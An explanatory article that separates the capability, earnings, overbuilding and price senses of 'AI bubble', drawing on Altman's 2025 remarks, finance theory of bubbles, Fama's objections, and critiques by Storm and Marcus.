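# Is "AI bubble" a claim about AI capabilities or about asset prices?

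## What do people mean when they say "AI bubble"?

"AI bubble" expresses the worry that the boom in artificial intelligence has grown faster than is justified. Investors, journalists and executives took up the phrase in 2025 as money poured into the field, and it was widespread by the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell sharply. In finance, a bubble is roughly a price far above what the asset is worth, but in discussions of AI the word covers much more than prices.

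Some of the money buys shares in chip makers such as Nvidia, in cloud companies that rent out computing power, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, and in AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The usual measure of what investors think a listed company is worth is its market capitalisation, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. By this measure, a handful of technology companies had come to dominate the American market by August 2025. That month, *Sam Altman might be right* (Edwards, 2025) quoted the Bloomberg columnist John Authers as saying that 2% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made up almost 40% of its value.

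The rest of the money pays for building. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, which here means mostly chips and the data centres that house them. Landoni and Wang, in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, put AI-related capital expenditure for 2025 at somewhere between $260 billion and $400 billion. That was 13 to 20% of the yearly revenue of seven large US technology firms taken together, and Microsoft alone planned to spend between a third and a half of its previous year's revenue. Commitments have grown since. Exploding Topics, a company that compiles market and search statistics, cites a CNBC report from November 2026 that Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, against revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. (The commitments fall due over years and the revenue is for three months, so the gap is narrower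 than it looks, though still very wide.)

### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who calls all this a bubble may be making any of four claims, and often does not say which.

The *capability claim* is that AI systems cannot do, or will not soon do, what their promoters say. A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot made it in August 2025, under *Sam Altman Says 'Yes,' AI Is In a Bubble* (2025). The commenter argued that investors assume today's chatbots will lead directly to superhuman AI within a few years, but "once the limitations set in there will be a pulling back". In this version, investors withdraw because the technology has disappointed them.

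The *earnings claim* is that AI, however capable, will not bring its sellers enough profit. In an October 2025 article on OpenAI's valuation, Fortune (2025) noted that the company was not yet making money, and that fears of a bubble could grow if its products and its competitors' "don't meet the expectations of investors". This wording is ambiguous, because a product can disappoint investors by working badly or by working well and earning little. A clearer example came that August, when technology shares fell, partly, according to Fortune (2025), because of an MIT report that 95% of companies investing in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) were seeing no return. The MIT researchers blamed poor integration and "learning gaps" inside the companies, not the quality of the models. Customers who see no return may stop paying for AI even if the models are capable.

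The *overbuilding claim* is that companies are spending more on chips and data centres than they will earn from using them. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that opposes the spread of data centres, has made this claim on behalf of the towns that host them. If there is an AI bubble and it pops, Finn said, the buildings become "stranded assets that communities are going to be left footing the bill for". By November 2025, professional investors were voicing the same worry. For the first time in two decades, respondents to Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers judged that companies were "overinvesting" (Fortune, 2025).

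The *price claim* is that AI-related assets cost more than their expected future profits justify. It compares an asset's price with its fundamental value, which is the cash the asset is expected to pay its owner, discounted for time and risk. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made the claim in July 2025. *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Slok considered the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 more overvalued, relative to fundamentals, than the ten largest were at the height of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

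A bubble in valuations can deflate without a crash or any bad news about the technology. In March 2026 the market analyst John Higgins told Fortune (2026) that, judged by valuation, "there's an argument that the bubble has burst". He was looking at the price-earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. For the big technology companies, that ratio had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic. The ratio can fall because the price drops or because profits rise faster than the price.

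The claims about capabilities and asset prices are connected, though mostly in one direction. If AI systems turn out to be much less useful than buyers expect, revenue falls short, data centres stand idle and shares priced for success lose value. But shares can be overpriced, or companies can build too many data centres, even when the systems do everything their makers promised.

### Optimistic pricing and optimistic building

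The overbuilding claim and the price claim are the easiest to confuse, because both are about money and they tend to appear in the news together. Landoni and Wang, who teach finance at the business school CEIBS, distinguish investors who price AI optimistically from firms that invest optimistically in AI infrastructure. "These are logically separate claims", they write. If every data centre fills with paying customers, but shareholders paid a price that assumed twice the resulting profit, the shares were overpriced even though nobody overbuilt. If a cloud company wastes half its budget on data centres nobody needs, but the market expected this and had already marked down the shares, the company overbuilt even though its shares were fairly priced.

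The second case is plausible. Landoni and Wang think technology firms may command high prices *despite* investors' doubts about their AI spending. They note that the S&P 500 looked expensive by its own history, at 20 to 25 times earnings, and that the index without the big technology firms looked even more extreme by that standard. Enthusiasm for AI cannot fully explain this. Low real interest rates and plentiful money also raise the price of almost everything.

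Whether firms have overbuilt calls for different arithmetic, with no share prices in it at all. Landoni and Wang walk through a calculation by the investor Harris Kupperman:

- Take $400 billion of AI capital expenditure in 2025 and assume the assets last ten years. They then lose $40 billion of value a year.
- Suppose a quarter of each dollar of revenue is left over to cover that loss. Breaking even then takes $160 billion of revenue a year.
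- A decent return on the money takes $400 to $500 billion a year, and that is for a single year's building.

Landoni and Wang compare this with estimated AI revenue of $15 to $20 billion. They note that ten years is a generous life for the equipment, since estimates for AI chips run from three to six. At five years, the yearly loss doubles to $80 billion and the break-even revenue to $320 billion. But their revenue estimate is now far too low. By the CNBC figure above, Anthropic alone took in about as much in one quarter of 2026 as they had estimated for the whole field. Spending has risen too, so the higher revenue does not refute the overbuilding claim, but the 2025 ratio no longer describes the market.

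### What Sam Altman said in August 2025

The remark that did most to attach the word "bubble" to the AI industry came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco on Thursday 14 August 2025. OpenAI had launched its GPT-5 models the week before and was facing a backlash from users who missed the older ones. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* says the conversation was on the record, but the room was loud and the columnist's phone missed enough that the quotations rely partly on handwritten notes. Small differences between outlets are therefore to be expected. One quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI "totally screwed up some things" in the launch, while Platformer has "definitely" instead of "totally".

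Reports of what Altman said about a bubble are closely consistent. He said that in a bubble "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth", and gave the dot-com years as the example, when the internet really was important and people got carried away. In his view, investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and AI was also "the most important thing to happen in a very long time". He said the valuations of some start-ups with "three people and an idea" were "insane" and that somebody would get burned.

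Of the four claims, this is a price claim, and a fairly narrow one, aimed mostly at small private companies. Altman rejected the capability claim. He was not claiming overbuilding either, at least not about OpenAI, which he expected to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres while economists worried. Roytburg (2025) reports, in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, that Altman also said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them, which is a complaint about having built too little. One Slashdot reader summed up his message as "you should be giving your money to Sam", and the position was convenient for the head of a very large AI company whose small rivals compete with it for staff and venture capital.

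Altman said "bubble" three times in fifteen seconds and joked about the headlines that would follow. Many of the resulting stories applied the word to the technology, although he had applied it to investors. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman points to AI ‘bubble’* (2025) opened by reporting that Altman "described artificial intelligence as a 'bubble'". Quartz's *Sam Altman sees an AI bubble forming* reported that he had called AI both the most important technology in decades and "an overhyped bubble". Roytburg wrote that Altman "believes that AI is a 'bubble'", then immediately quoted the two answers that show otherwise. CNBC was more careful. In its version, as relayed by OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman sees AI bubble forming as industry spending surges*, Altman thought the AI *market* was in a bubble, which keeps the claim about prices.

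The remark changed as people repeated it. In September, Fortune (2025) quoted Altman, from The Verge's report, as saying "Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money", though nobody yet knew which investors, while "a lot of people" would make a fortune. In October, also in Fortune, Shontell (2025), in *How business leaders can survive a ‘phenomenal’ AI bubble*, reported that Altman had announced the bubble was going to pop, and quoted him as saying "A lot of people are going to lose a phenomenal amount of money". "A lot of people" now described the losers instead of the winners. Mishearing him in a noisy restaurant could explain a changed adverb, but it is unlikely to explain this change, because Fortune had printed the other version three weeks earlier.

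Altman's emphasis also shifted. In late September, on a tour of a data centre site in Abilene, Texas, he was asked about a bubble and said there would be "booms and busts" over the decades and that "people will overinvest and lose money". That is closer to the overbuilding claim, but it covers so long a period that it commits him to very little.

### Writers who reject the word because AI works

Some commentators reject the word "bubble" because they take it as an insult to the technology. Norman (2026), in *Don't Mistake AI Hype for a Bubble*, writes that the word suggests people are chasing something "fundamentally hollow". Norman, who invests in start-ups, replies that whether AI works is not in question, because it drafts documents, answers customers and writes software. Norman no longer writes code by hand.

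This argument addresses the capability claim but not the price claim, as Norman more or less concedes by allowing that some companies "will prove overvalued". Norman holds that in a true bubble the technology fades away once the speculation ends. Yet the essay's main historical example is the dot-com crash, after which the internet became the foundation of the modern economy. By Norman's definition the dot-com bubble was not a bubble, which is a serious drawback of using that definition to argue that AI isn't one.

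Days after Altman's dinner, Edwards argued in Fortune that AI was not a bubble "of fundamentals" because OpenAI had about $13 billion in yearly revenue, though some shares did look overvalued. Edwards defined a classic bubble as one in which assets are not worth their price and never will be, or in which the value underneath is close to zero, as with Dutch tulip bulbs in 1637. But the first half of that definition is a claim about price. OpenAI's revenue shows that the company was worth more than nothing, but not whether it was worth the $500 billion that investors were then discussing.

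Some people reject the word "bubble" because of timing, not because the technology works. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, told Nolan that 2025 was "a 1996 moment", not a 1999 one, meaning that the boom was early and prices had room to rise. He accepts that "bubble" is a claim about prices, but denies that it was true yet.

The investor who writes on Substack as goldmandavid proposes two spellings to distinguish two senses of "bubble". A "little-b" bubble forms around a technology whose valuation and perceived importance far exceed its actual impact, such as the metaverse or NFTs (tradable digital certificates). A "Big-B" Bubble forms around a technology that matters, and does far more damage when it bursts, as the internet bubble did. goldmandavid doesn't consider AI a little-b bubble, but thinks it will more likely than not become a Big-B one. The investor also admits having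 wrongly concluded that because a technology works and creates value, "it cannot also sit within a bubble".

### How widely people use the phrase

*A Framework for Identifying Stock Market Bubbles Using Data and Sentiment* (El Alj, 2025) found little Google search interest in the phrase through most of 2024, a jump in the spring of 2025 and a peak that autumn. Google Trends scores the busiest week in the chosen period as 100, so it measures relative interest and not the number of people searching. On that scale, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *U.S. Google searches for AI bubble skyrockets 950%*, American searches for "AI bubble" rose from 8 to 84 in the year to mid-November 2025, after reaching 100 in the week ending 1 November. An earlier burst had peaked in late August, soon after Altman's dinner and the MIT report. AllMind AI's *Here's one clear sign investors aren't worrying about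 an AI bubble* summarises a Deutsche Bank note that found searches had fallen back to 15% of that peak.

In June 2026, *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that nearly 55% of Americans polled were "very concerned" about the financial threat of an AI bubble. In February, YouGov (2026) had asked about AI investment without using the word "bubble", and 54% said companies were investing too much, against 4% who said too little. That 54% may not be making the overbuilding claim, because a person who dislikes AI can think any amount of investment is too much, even if it pays off well. In the same poll, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 58% had little or no trust in it.

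Bank of America asks fund managers more precise questions. FI Desk's *Investor Demand* reported that 45% of those surveyed in November 2025 named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great harm. That was up from 30% a month before, although the share who believed AI stocks *were* in a bubble slipped one point to 53%. Their views on corporate investment also shifted, and those who thought companies were overinvesting now outnumbered those who thought they were underinvesting by 20 points.

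A year later the bubble was again the top tail risk, named by 34% of managers compared with 23% in October 2026, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). The figure is lower than the one for 2025, but managers pick a single biggest risk, so the result depends partly on what else worries them. In the previous two months, their top risk had been rising bond yields. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) cautions that such answers record managers' views and do not establish that a bubble exists. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reported the answers to separate questions about investment. 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler (one of the few giant cloud companies that build most AI data centres) to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more.

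None of these polls asked respondents what they took "AI bubble" to mean, and no other survey appears to have done so. The 55% of Americans who are very concerned could be worried about their pensions, an idle data centre nearby or a technology they think is a fraud. The comments on Slashdot give some idea of the range of meanings, though they are not a representative sample. Under the news item about Altman, one reader expected the bubble to burst when AI hit its technical limits. Another pointed to Nvidia's shares, then trading at almost 60 times earnings. A third expected it to burst once a few big platforms controlled the training data, and a fourth blamed the American tax code.

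## What is a bubble in finance?

In finance, a bubble is usually the part of an asset's price that its expected future cash does not justify. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025) compared how 122 papers from eleven research areas used the word. The most common meaning was a gap between an asset's price and the present value of the cash investors expect from it. Some writers defined a bubble by the shape of the price path alone, as a long rise that ended in a collapse.

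These definitions classify some real cases differently. A share that stays overpriced for years and never collapses is a bubble by the cash definition but not by the price-path one. A share that soars on good news and crashes on bad news fits the price-path definition, even if investors paid a sensible price each day given what they knew. The price claim uses the cash definition.

### Price, fundamental value and what is left over

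The economist Joseph Stiglitz stated the idea in 1990. As Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, summarise it, an asset has a bubble component if its price is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and not because of fundamentals. In symbols:

P = F + B

P is the price, F the fundamental value and B the bubble component.

*Rational Bubbles* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) derives this equation from what the owner of a share receives. After a year, the owner has a dividend (a cash payment to shareholders) and a share to sell. The price the next buyer will pay depends on the next dividend and the next resale price, and so on. F is the discounted value of all the dividends. B is what remains of the resale price, discounted to today, as the sale moves further into the future. B is normally zero because discounting shrinks distant sums towards zero. If B is positive,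 today's buyers are paying that amount for the chance to resell, with no dividends behind it. Money is the extreme case. A banknote pays no dividend, so its F is zero, and people accept it only because they expect others to accept it later.

### What a company is worth

Estimating F means forecasting cash for ever. The usual short cut is the Gordon growth formula:

V = C / (r − g)

V is the fundamental value, C is the cash the owner will receive next year, and g is the yearly rate at which that cash grows. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which investors mark down future money to compare it with money today. Next year's cash is worth C / (1 + r) today, and each later year's cash is worth (1 + g) / (1 + r) times as much as the previous year's. As long as r is larger than g, the present values of all future years' cash add up to V = C / (r − g).

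Suppose a company will make a profit of $50 billion next year and pays all its profit to its shareholders. (Real companies keep some back to invest, which complicates the calculation.) If the profit grows 4% a year indefinitely and investors discount it at 9%, the company is worth 50 / (0.09 − 0.04), or $1,000 billion. Investors might then raise their discount rate to 10% because government bonds have started to pay more, or because they have become more nervous about risk. The company would then be worth 50 / (0.10 − 0.04), or $833 billion. Its value would have fallen by 17%, although it sells the same products to the same customers and its technology works as well as before.

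The growth rate matters just as much. With r at 9%, cutting g from 4% to 3% also lowers the value to $833 billion, and raising g to 5% increases it to $1,250 billion. The first ten years of profit account for only about $375 billion of the original $1,000 billion, so most of the value comes from later profits, which nobody can forecast well.

### Why a bubble component has to grow

Suppose the same company sells for $1,200 billion, so that F is $1,000 billion and B is $200 billion. Its buyers want a 9% annual return. They get it on the first $1,000 billion, as $50 billion in cash and $40 billion in added value. The other $200 billion brings no cash, so B must rise to $218 billion within the year to give them the same return. If buyers expected B to stay at $200 billion, they would expect to earn $90 billion on $1,200 billion, or 7.5%. They could earn more elsewhere, so they would sell, and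 the bubble would disappear.

F therefore grows at 4% a year and B at 9%. B starts as a sixth of the price and makes up about a quarter after ten years and about two-thirds after fifty. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) proves more generally that, for assets that pay dividends, a bubble's share of the price rises towards 100% for as long as the bubble lasts. If buyers know that the bubble may burst, it has to grow faster still. With a 10% chance each year that B vanishes, B must rise 21% in each year it survives, to about $242 billion after the first, to compensate buyers for the risk.

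Economists call this a *rational bubble*, because nobody in it is making a mistake. Diba and Grossman (1988), in *On the Inception of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*, showed that a rational bubble in a share must start on the first day of trading, and that it eventually bursts and cannot restart. A rational bubble therefore poorly explains a boom in companies that have traded for decades, such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

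Hirano and Toda add that a rational bubble is impossible if the dividend yield, the dividend divided by the price, settles at a steady level above zero. In their simplest example, the price and the dividend never change, so the discounted dividends add up to exactly the price. They also proved that the share prices in a 2018 model of "rational stock price bubbles" by Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang contain no such bubble. By their count, 68 papers on bubble theory had cited it as a model of a rational bubble.

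### How overpricing can last

If strictly rational investors cannot easily produce a bubble in shares, some investors must be mistaken, unable to act, or using other people's money. In a lecture reported by the Becker Friedman Institute, the Princeton economist José Scheinkman told students that asking whether prices are too high or too low never gets very far. He preferred to ask what mechanism generates the bubble.

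A bubble can grow because people buy an asset expecting to resell it at a higher price. Investors who have watched a price rise tend to expect it to keep rising, and buy for that reason. Professionals who think the price is too high may buy too, planning to sell before everyone else does. Buying by both groups pushes the price up further, which seems to confirm the forecast.

Another explanation depends on disagreement among investors. A pessimist can bet against a share by short selling, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. Suppose half of investors think a company is worth $1,200 billion and half think $800 billion. If both can bet freely, the price will settle somewhere in between. If short selling is difficult or expensive, the pessimists can only stay away, and the optimists set the price. Edward Miller described this in 1977,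 and Michael Harrison and David Kreps developed a version the following year. In his introduction to a book by Scheinkman, Stiglitz points out that much of standard theory instead assumes that investors all hold the same beliefs and face no limits on short sales.

Disagreement among investors can also raise prices through resale. Even the most optimistic buyer may pay more for a share than they think it is worth, because they might later sell it to someone still more optimistic. Scheinkman calls this a *resale option*. According to a passage quoted in an Investing.com *Book Review*, the option is worth more when beliefs swing more widely, which widens the gap between price and fundamental value and increases trading volume. The start-ups with "three people and an idea" that Altman called overvalued are especially exposed to this kind of overpricing, since outsiders can rarely borrow and sell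 shares in a private company.

Fama, who objects to the whole idea of bubbles, doubts that costly short selling matters so much. He told The Joe Walker Podcast, in the episode *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that shares are expensive to short, but he was not sure that this should destroy a market's efficiency.

Credit can also keep prices high. Imagine an asset that will be worth either $200 or nothing, with equal chances. Ignoring interest, it is worth $100. Someone who buys it for $150 with borrowed money, and can walk away from the debt, makes $50 if it ends up worth $200. If it ends up worthless, the lender takes the loss. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale built a model of bubbles on this effect in 2000. The historian Charles Kindleberger and the economist Hyman Minsky described the wider cycle, in which a new technology or market attracts lending, the lending raises prices, and the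 higher-priced assets serve as security for more lending until borrowers can no longer pay. Wang and Chen judged in May 2026 that AI had not produced the household debts of a housing bubble, but that this account would become more relevant if companies paid for more of their building with debt.

### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, dislikes the word "bubble" so much that he cancelled his subscription to *The Economist* over its use. He objects because anyone who tests whether the market has priced a share properly needs a model of the proper price. If the price and the model disagree, either the market or the model is wrong, and the test cannot show which. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls this the *joint-hypothesis problem*.

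The company in the example above trades at $1,000 billion. An analyst who discounts at 10% calls it 20% too expensive, and an analyst who discounts at 9% calls it fairly priced. They agree on next year's profit and its growth but disagree about how much return investors should require for the risk, which nobody can observe directly.

Later returns do not show whether there was a bubble either. When poor returns follow high prices, investors may have overpaid, or they may have been content with a lower return while times were good, which is how Cochrane (2013), explaining Fama's work, reads the pattern. Fama wrote in 1991 that irrational bubbles were "indistinguishable from rational time-varying expected returns". For the same reason, prices cannot prove that the market is right. Fama leaned towards the rational explanation, but conceded that the tests had not established it and probably never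 could.

Tests that use prices alone have the same problem. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) tests for explosive growth in the share prices of large technology and chip companies. Several of these rose far more than the Nasdaq index, which roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025. Either a growing B or a series of upward revisions to profit forecasts would produce explosive growth. Baumann and Janischewski quote a 2007 interview in which Fama defended buyers of internet shares because most people then expected the internet to revolutionise business, so companies with a head start looked likely to do very well. Someone who paid a high price for an AI company in 2025 could offer the same defence.

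Asked on the podcast about GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares shot up in 2021, Fama agreed that a price can get out of line when enough people rush to buy, but he called such cases exceptions. He thinks people should call a price rise a bubble only if they can forecast the fall. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he denied that anyone had found such declines to be predictable.

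### What sharp run-ups predict

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point within the next two years. By that definition, 21 of the 40 run-ups were followed by a crash.

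They found that Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the following year but had gained nothing after two years, the same as the market as a whole. Outcomes varied widely around that average. The industries that crashed lost 42% over two years, while the others gained 46%. Software shares, which met the test in March 1999, rose another 54% in a year, but a year after that they were 36% below their March 1999 level. Health-care shares, which met it in April 1978, were up 70% two years later.

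The chance of a crash was another matter. It rose steeply with the size of the run-up, in the United States and in a separate sample of industry sectors abroad from 1987 to 2012:

| Rise over two years, at least | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
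| Any two years, for comparison | – | 14% | – | 24% |

The chance of a further boom did not rise correspondingly. After a 100% run-up, only 18% of American industries beat cash by 40% or more over the next two years.

Even so, it would have been hard to make money from this knowledge. In the industries that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met the test, at a level 30% higher. A short seller who correctly identified the bubble would have taken that loss before prices fell. This is one reason overpricing can persist even when many people see it.

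Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the run-ups that crashed. Prices in those industries had swung more and accelerated more sharply, companies had issued more new shares, and young firms' shares had risen more than old firms'. Some of these features predicted lower returns as well as crashes, which goes against Fama's view. Sales growth did not help identify the crashes in the American data, though it had some predictive power abroad. Fast-growing AI revenue is therefore weaker reassurance against a crash than it first appears.

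Forty episodes is a small sample, and many belong to the same booms. Four of them are parts of the dot-com boom under different industry names. The finding about average returns also depends on the comparison, because the market itself did badly after these run-ups. The 40 industries trailed cash by 10% over two years, while American industries in general beat it by 21%, but the estimate for the 40 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The *Book Review* quotes Scheinkman's worry that "we know next to nothing about false positives" in bubble warnings. Greenwood and colleagues found that 19 of their 40 warnings were followed by no crash within two years, which gives at least a first estimate of the false positive rate.

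"Bubbles for Fama" does not claim to have settled the argument with Fama. Investors may reasonably raise their valuation of a new industry on each piece of good news until something disappoints them, which would produce a boom and a crash with no mispricing at any point. A price can be fair despite a 53% chance of a crash if the gains in the other cases are large enough to make up for it.

### A price claim contains a profit forecast

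At a discount rate of 9%, the $1,200 billion price in the earlier example would be right if profits grew 4.8% a year instead of 4%. Anyone who calls that price a bubble is therefore forecasting slower profit growth or using a higher discount rate. For an AI company, the profit forecast depends partly on what its systems will be able to do, and also on rivals' prices and computing costs. Wang and Chen apply Fama's problem to AI shares, noting that a share that looks expensive may be overpriced, or the analyst's model may have left out a source of growth.

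Econlib, an online economics library, suggests that later inventions built on the internet might justify a decision to buy Yahoo shares at $240, so one can identify a bubble only after the fact. But even in hindsight, low profits don't prove there was a bubble, because a reasonable bet can also lose.

A fall in price does not prove there was a bubble. The company in the example lost 17% of its value when the discount rate rose from 9% to 10%, but its shares were correctly priced before and after.

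A bubble does not have to end in a fall in price. If the company's shares stay at $1,200 billion while its profits grow by 4% a year, its fundamental value catches up with the price in a little under five years. Until then, shareholders earn between 4% and 5% a year in dividends instead of the 9% they wanted.

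## What does the capability version claim, and how has it fared?

Some critics expect AI share prices to fall because they think the technology will disappoint. Their argument has three steps:

1. Share prices and data centre spending assume that AI will reach some level of ability.
2. Current methods will not reach that level.
3. So prices and spending must fall.

Step 1 is a claim about what investors believe, and only step 2 is a forecast about technology. A critic who is right about the technology still has no argument for a crash if investors never counted on that level of ability, or if share prices already reflected the risk. The level of ability also has to be the same in both steps. If investors need AI to be good enough to repay the data centres, showing that it will never match humans at everything implies nothing about prices, because AI could still reach the level investors need.

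Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, made the argument explicitly in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (September 2025). He claimed that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had reached their peak, and that building more data centres would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He concluded from this that the bubble was about to burst.

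### What do investors believe?

Storm thinks the boom rests on a belief that AI will make workers much more productive and raise profits to unprecedented levels. As evidence, Storm (2025) points out in a longer paper from that December, *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, that Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple traded at more than 40 times earnings. He infers that their shareholders must expect soaring profits.

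Inferring investors' beliefs from prices this way is subject to Fama's joint-hypothesis problem, because a low discount rate can produce the same ratio without unusual hopes. Apple's place on the list is another reason for caution, since it mainly sells phones. Even an investor who expects profits to soar may have no particular view of what AI will be able to do.

Some of Storm's own examples suggest that investors had doubts. In the Bank of America survey he cites, most fund managers already saw a bubble. Meta's shares fell 11% despite record revenue, because Mark Zuckerberg said he would increase AI spending "aggressively". Shareholders who expected superhuman AI to repay that spending would probably not have sold. Days after its chief executive voiced concern about the market, Goldman Sachs set up a team to finance AI infrastructure, but the bank can earn fees on that work whether or not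 it expects the data centres to be profitable.

American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) considers the possibility that investors, who need not believe in the technology, engineered the bubble to cash in through the largest stock market flotation in history. It compares them with Uber's backers, who sought a huge payday despite $33 billion in losses. On this account, prices depend on whether the next buyer will pay, so a technical disappointment would lower them only if it frightened that buyer. The comparison with Uber shows that such a strategy is possible, but not that AI's backers are following it.

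Checking step 1 directly would mean asking shareholders what they expect AI to do, by when, and what they would pay for the shares if AI could not do it. The Bank of America surveys ask about bubbles and overinvestment instead.

### Storm's four problems

Storm's December paper is the fullest version of the capability argument. Storm argues that scaling, the strategy of improving AI by adding more data, chips and money, "must fail". Only one of his four reasons concerns what AI can do.

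One problem is revenue. Storm cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the investment expected through 2030, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user. He doubts that customers will pay that much and says the cost of answering them keeps rising. A typical business query used fewer than 220 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in 2021 and about 22,000 by 2025. Over roughly the same period, the cost of a million tokens fell from $20 to $0.40. These figures imply that the cost of one exchange only doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents. Storm also cites a tenfold rise over two years in what AI applications spend on running models. Whether sellers can absorb either increase depends on what customers will pay for better answers.

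Storm makes OpenAI's position look worse than it was by miscounting its paying users. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, and gives this as about 4 million people, but it is 40 million. At the $20 a month he treats as the minimum, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year, about three times what he thinks OpenAI gets from all its paying ChatGPT users. That weakens his claim that little of OpenAI's income comes from outside the AI industry.

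Storm also expects a price war with Chinese developers, which requires their cheap models to work well. He compares DeepSeek's R1 model, at $0.14 per million tokens, with OpenAI's o1 at $7.50. A news site that processes 500 million tokens a month would pay $70 instead of $3,750. This is a claim about earnings, and it becomes stronger as the cheap models improve.

Technology firms set up separate legal entities that borrow to build data centres, which keeps the debt off the firms' balance sheets. Storm fears that the chips will be obsolete in two or three years, long before the loans are repaid. Chips lose value this quickly because the next generation is much better, so this worry depends on rapid technical progress.

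He then argues that companies cannot build the data centres in time. Gas turbines ordered in late 2025 would not arrive until 2030, and he expects the time to build a large data centre to grow from about two years to seven or more. This fits poorly with the "massive overcapacity" that he expects to set off the price war, because a shortage would let companies with working data centres charge more.

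Storm argues that scaling has hit a wall. He describes LLMs as elaborate autocomplete: they match patterns in text but have no sound "world model", an internal picture of how things work that would let them handle unfamiliar cases. He concludes that extra computing brings ever smaller improvements and that the models will never stop making things up. He cites a June 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that leading models failed a puzzle about moving discs between pegs even when given the solution method. He also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. His figure of $50 million for a 0.3% improvement is an illustration of diminishing returns, not a measurement.

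Storm's worries about revenue, debt and construction would have remained even if scaling had gone on working, because they are versions of the earnings and overbuilding claims and do not depend on the technical one. His later work relies less on the technical claim. In *Russell's Teapot* (2026), he names four red flags for the bubble: cash shortages at AI firms, a price war, trouble in private lending, and a mix of inflation and weak growth. None of them concerns what AI can do, though he still expects productivity to disappoint because people have to supervise AI tools and correct their errors.

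### Marcus and the work that computers can check

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a narrower objection about reliability. In 2025 he granted that AI tools help programmers somewhat, but denied that they could replace people who understand debugging or the design of large systems. He restated the objection in November 2026, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and explained why he did not expect similar success in medicine or business.

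His explanation depends on how the proof was checked. Alpöge and Claude used Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. They also used mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that volunteers and researchers had already written in Lean. With a checker like this, an AI system can fail thousands of times with little harm, because the computer rejects each bad attempt and the system tries again. No program can certify a diagnosis or a business plan in the same way, and a wrong one may look just like a right one until somebody acts on it.

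Marcus compares the proof with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. He ends with a complaint about capabilities, that AI is still not trustworthy enough for many uses, and a separate one about earnings, that it is not profitable enough to justify the investment.

His argument is a good reason not to treat AI's results in mathematics as representative of other work. But it cannot show that AI does badly there. That would require testing AI on tasks that no program can grade.

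Marcus's technical argument could hold even if Storm's fails. Storm said that progress was running out, but Marcus can accept that AI is improving quickly and still say that nobody can depend on it for work that is hard to check.

### Has progress stalled?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That was higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra predicted.

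The index has no natural unit, so five points are hard to interpret. Epoch's separate cybersecurity index gives some sense of scale. GPT-5.4 scored 157 on it in March 2026, and the two October leaders scored 171. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored 160, putting it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

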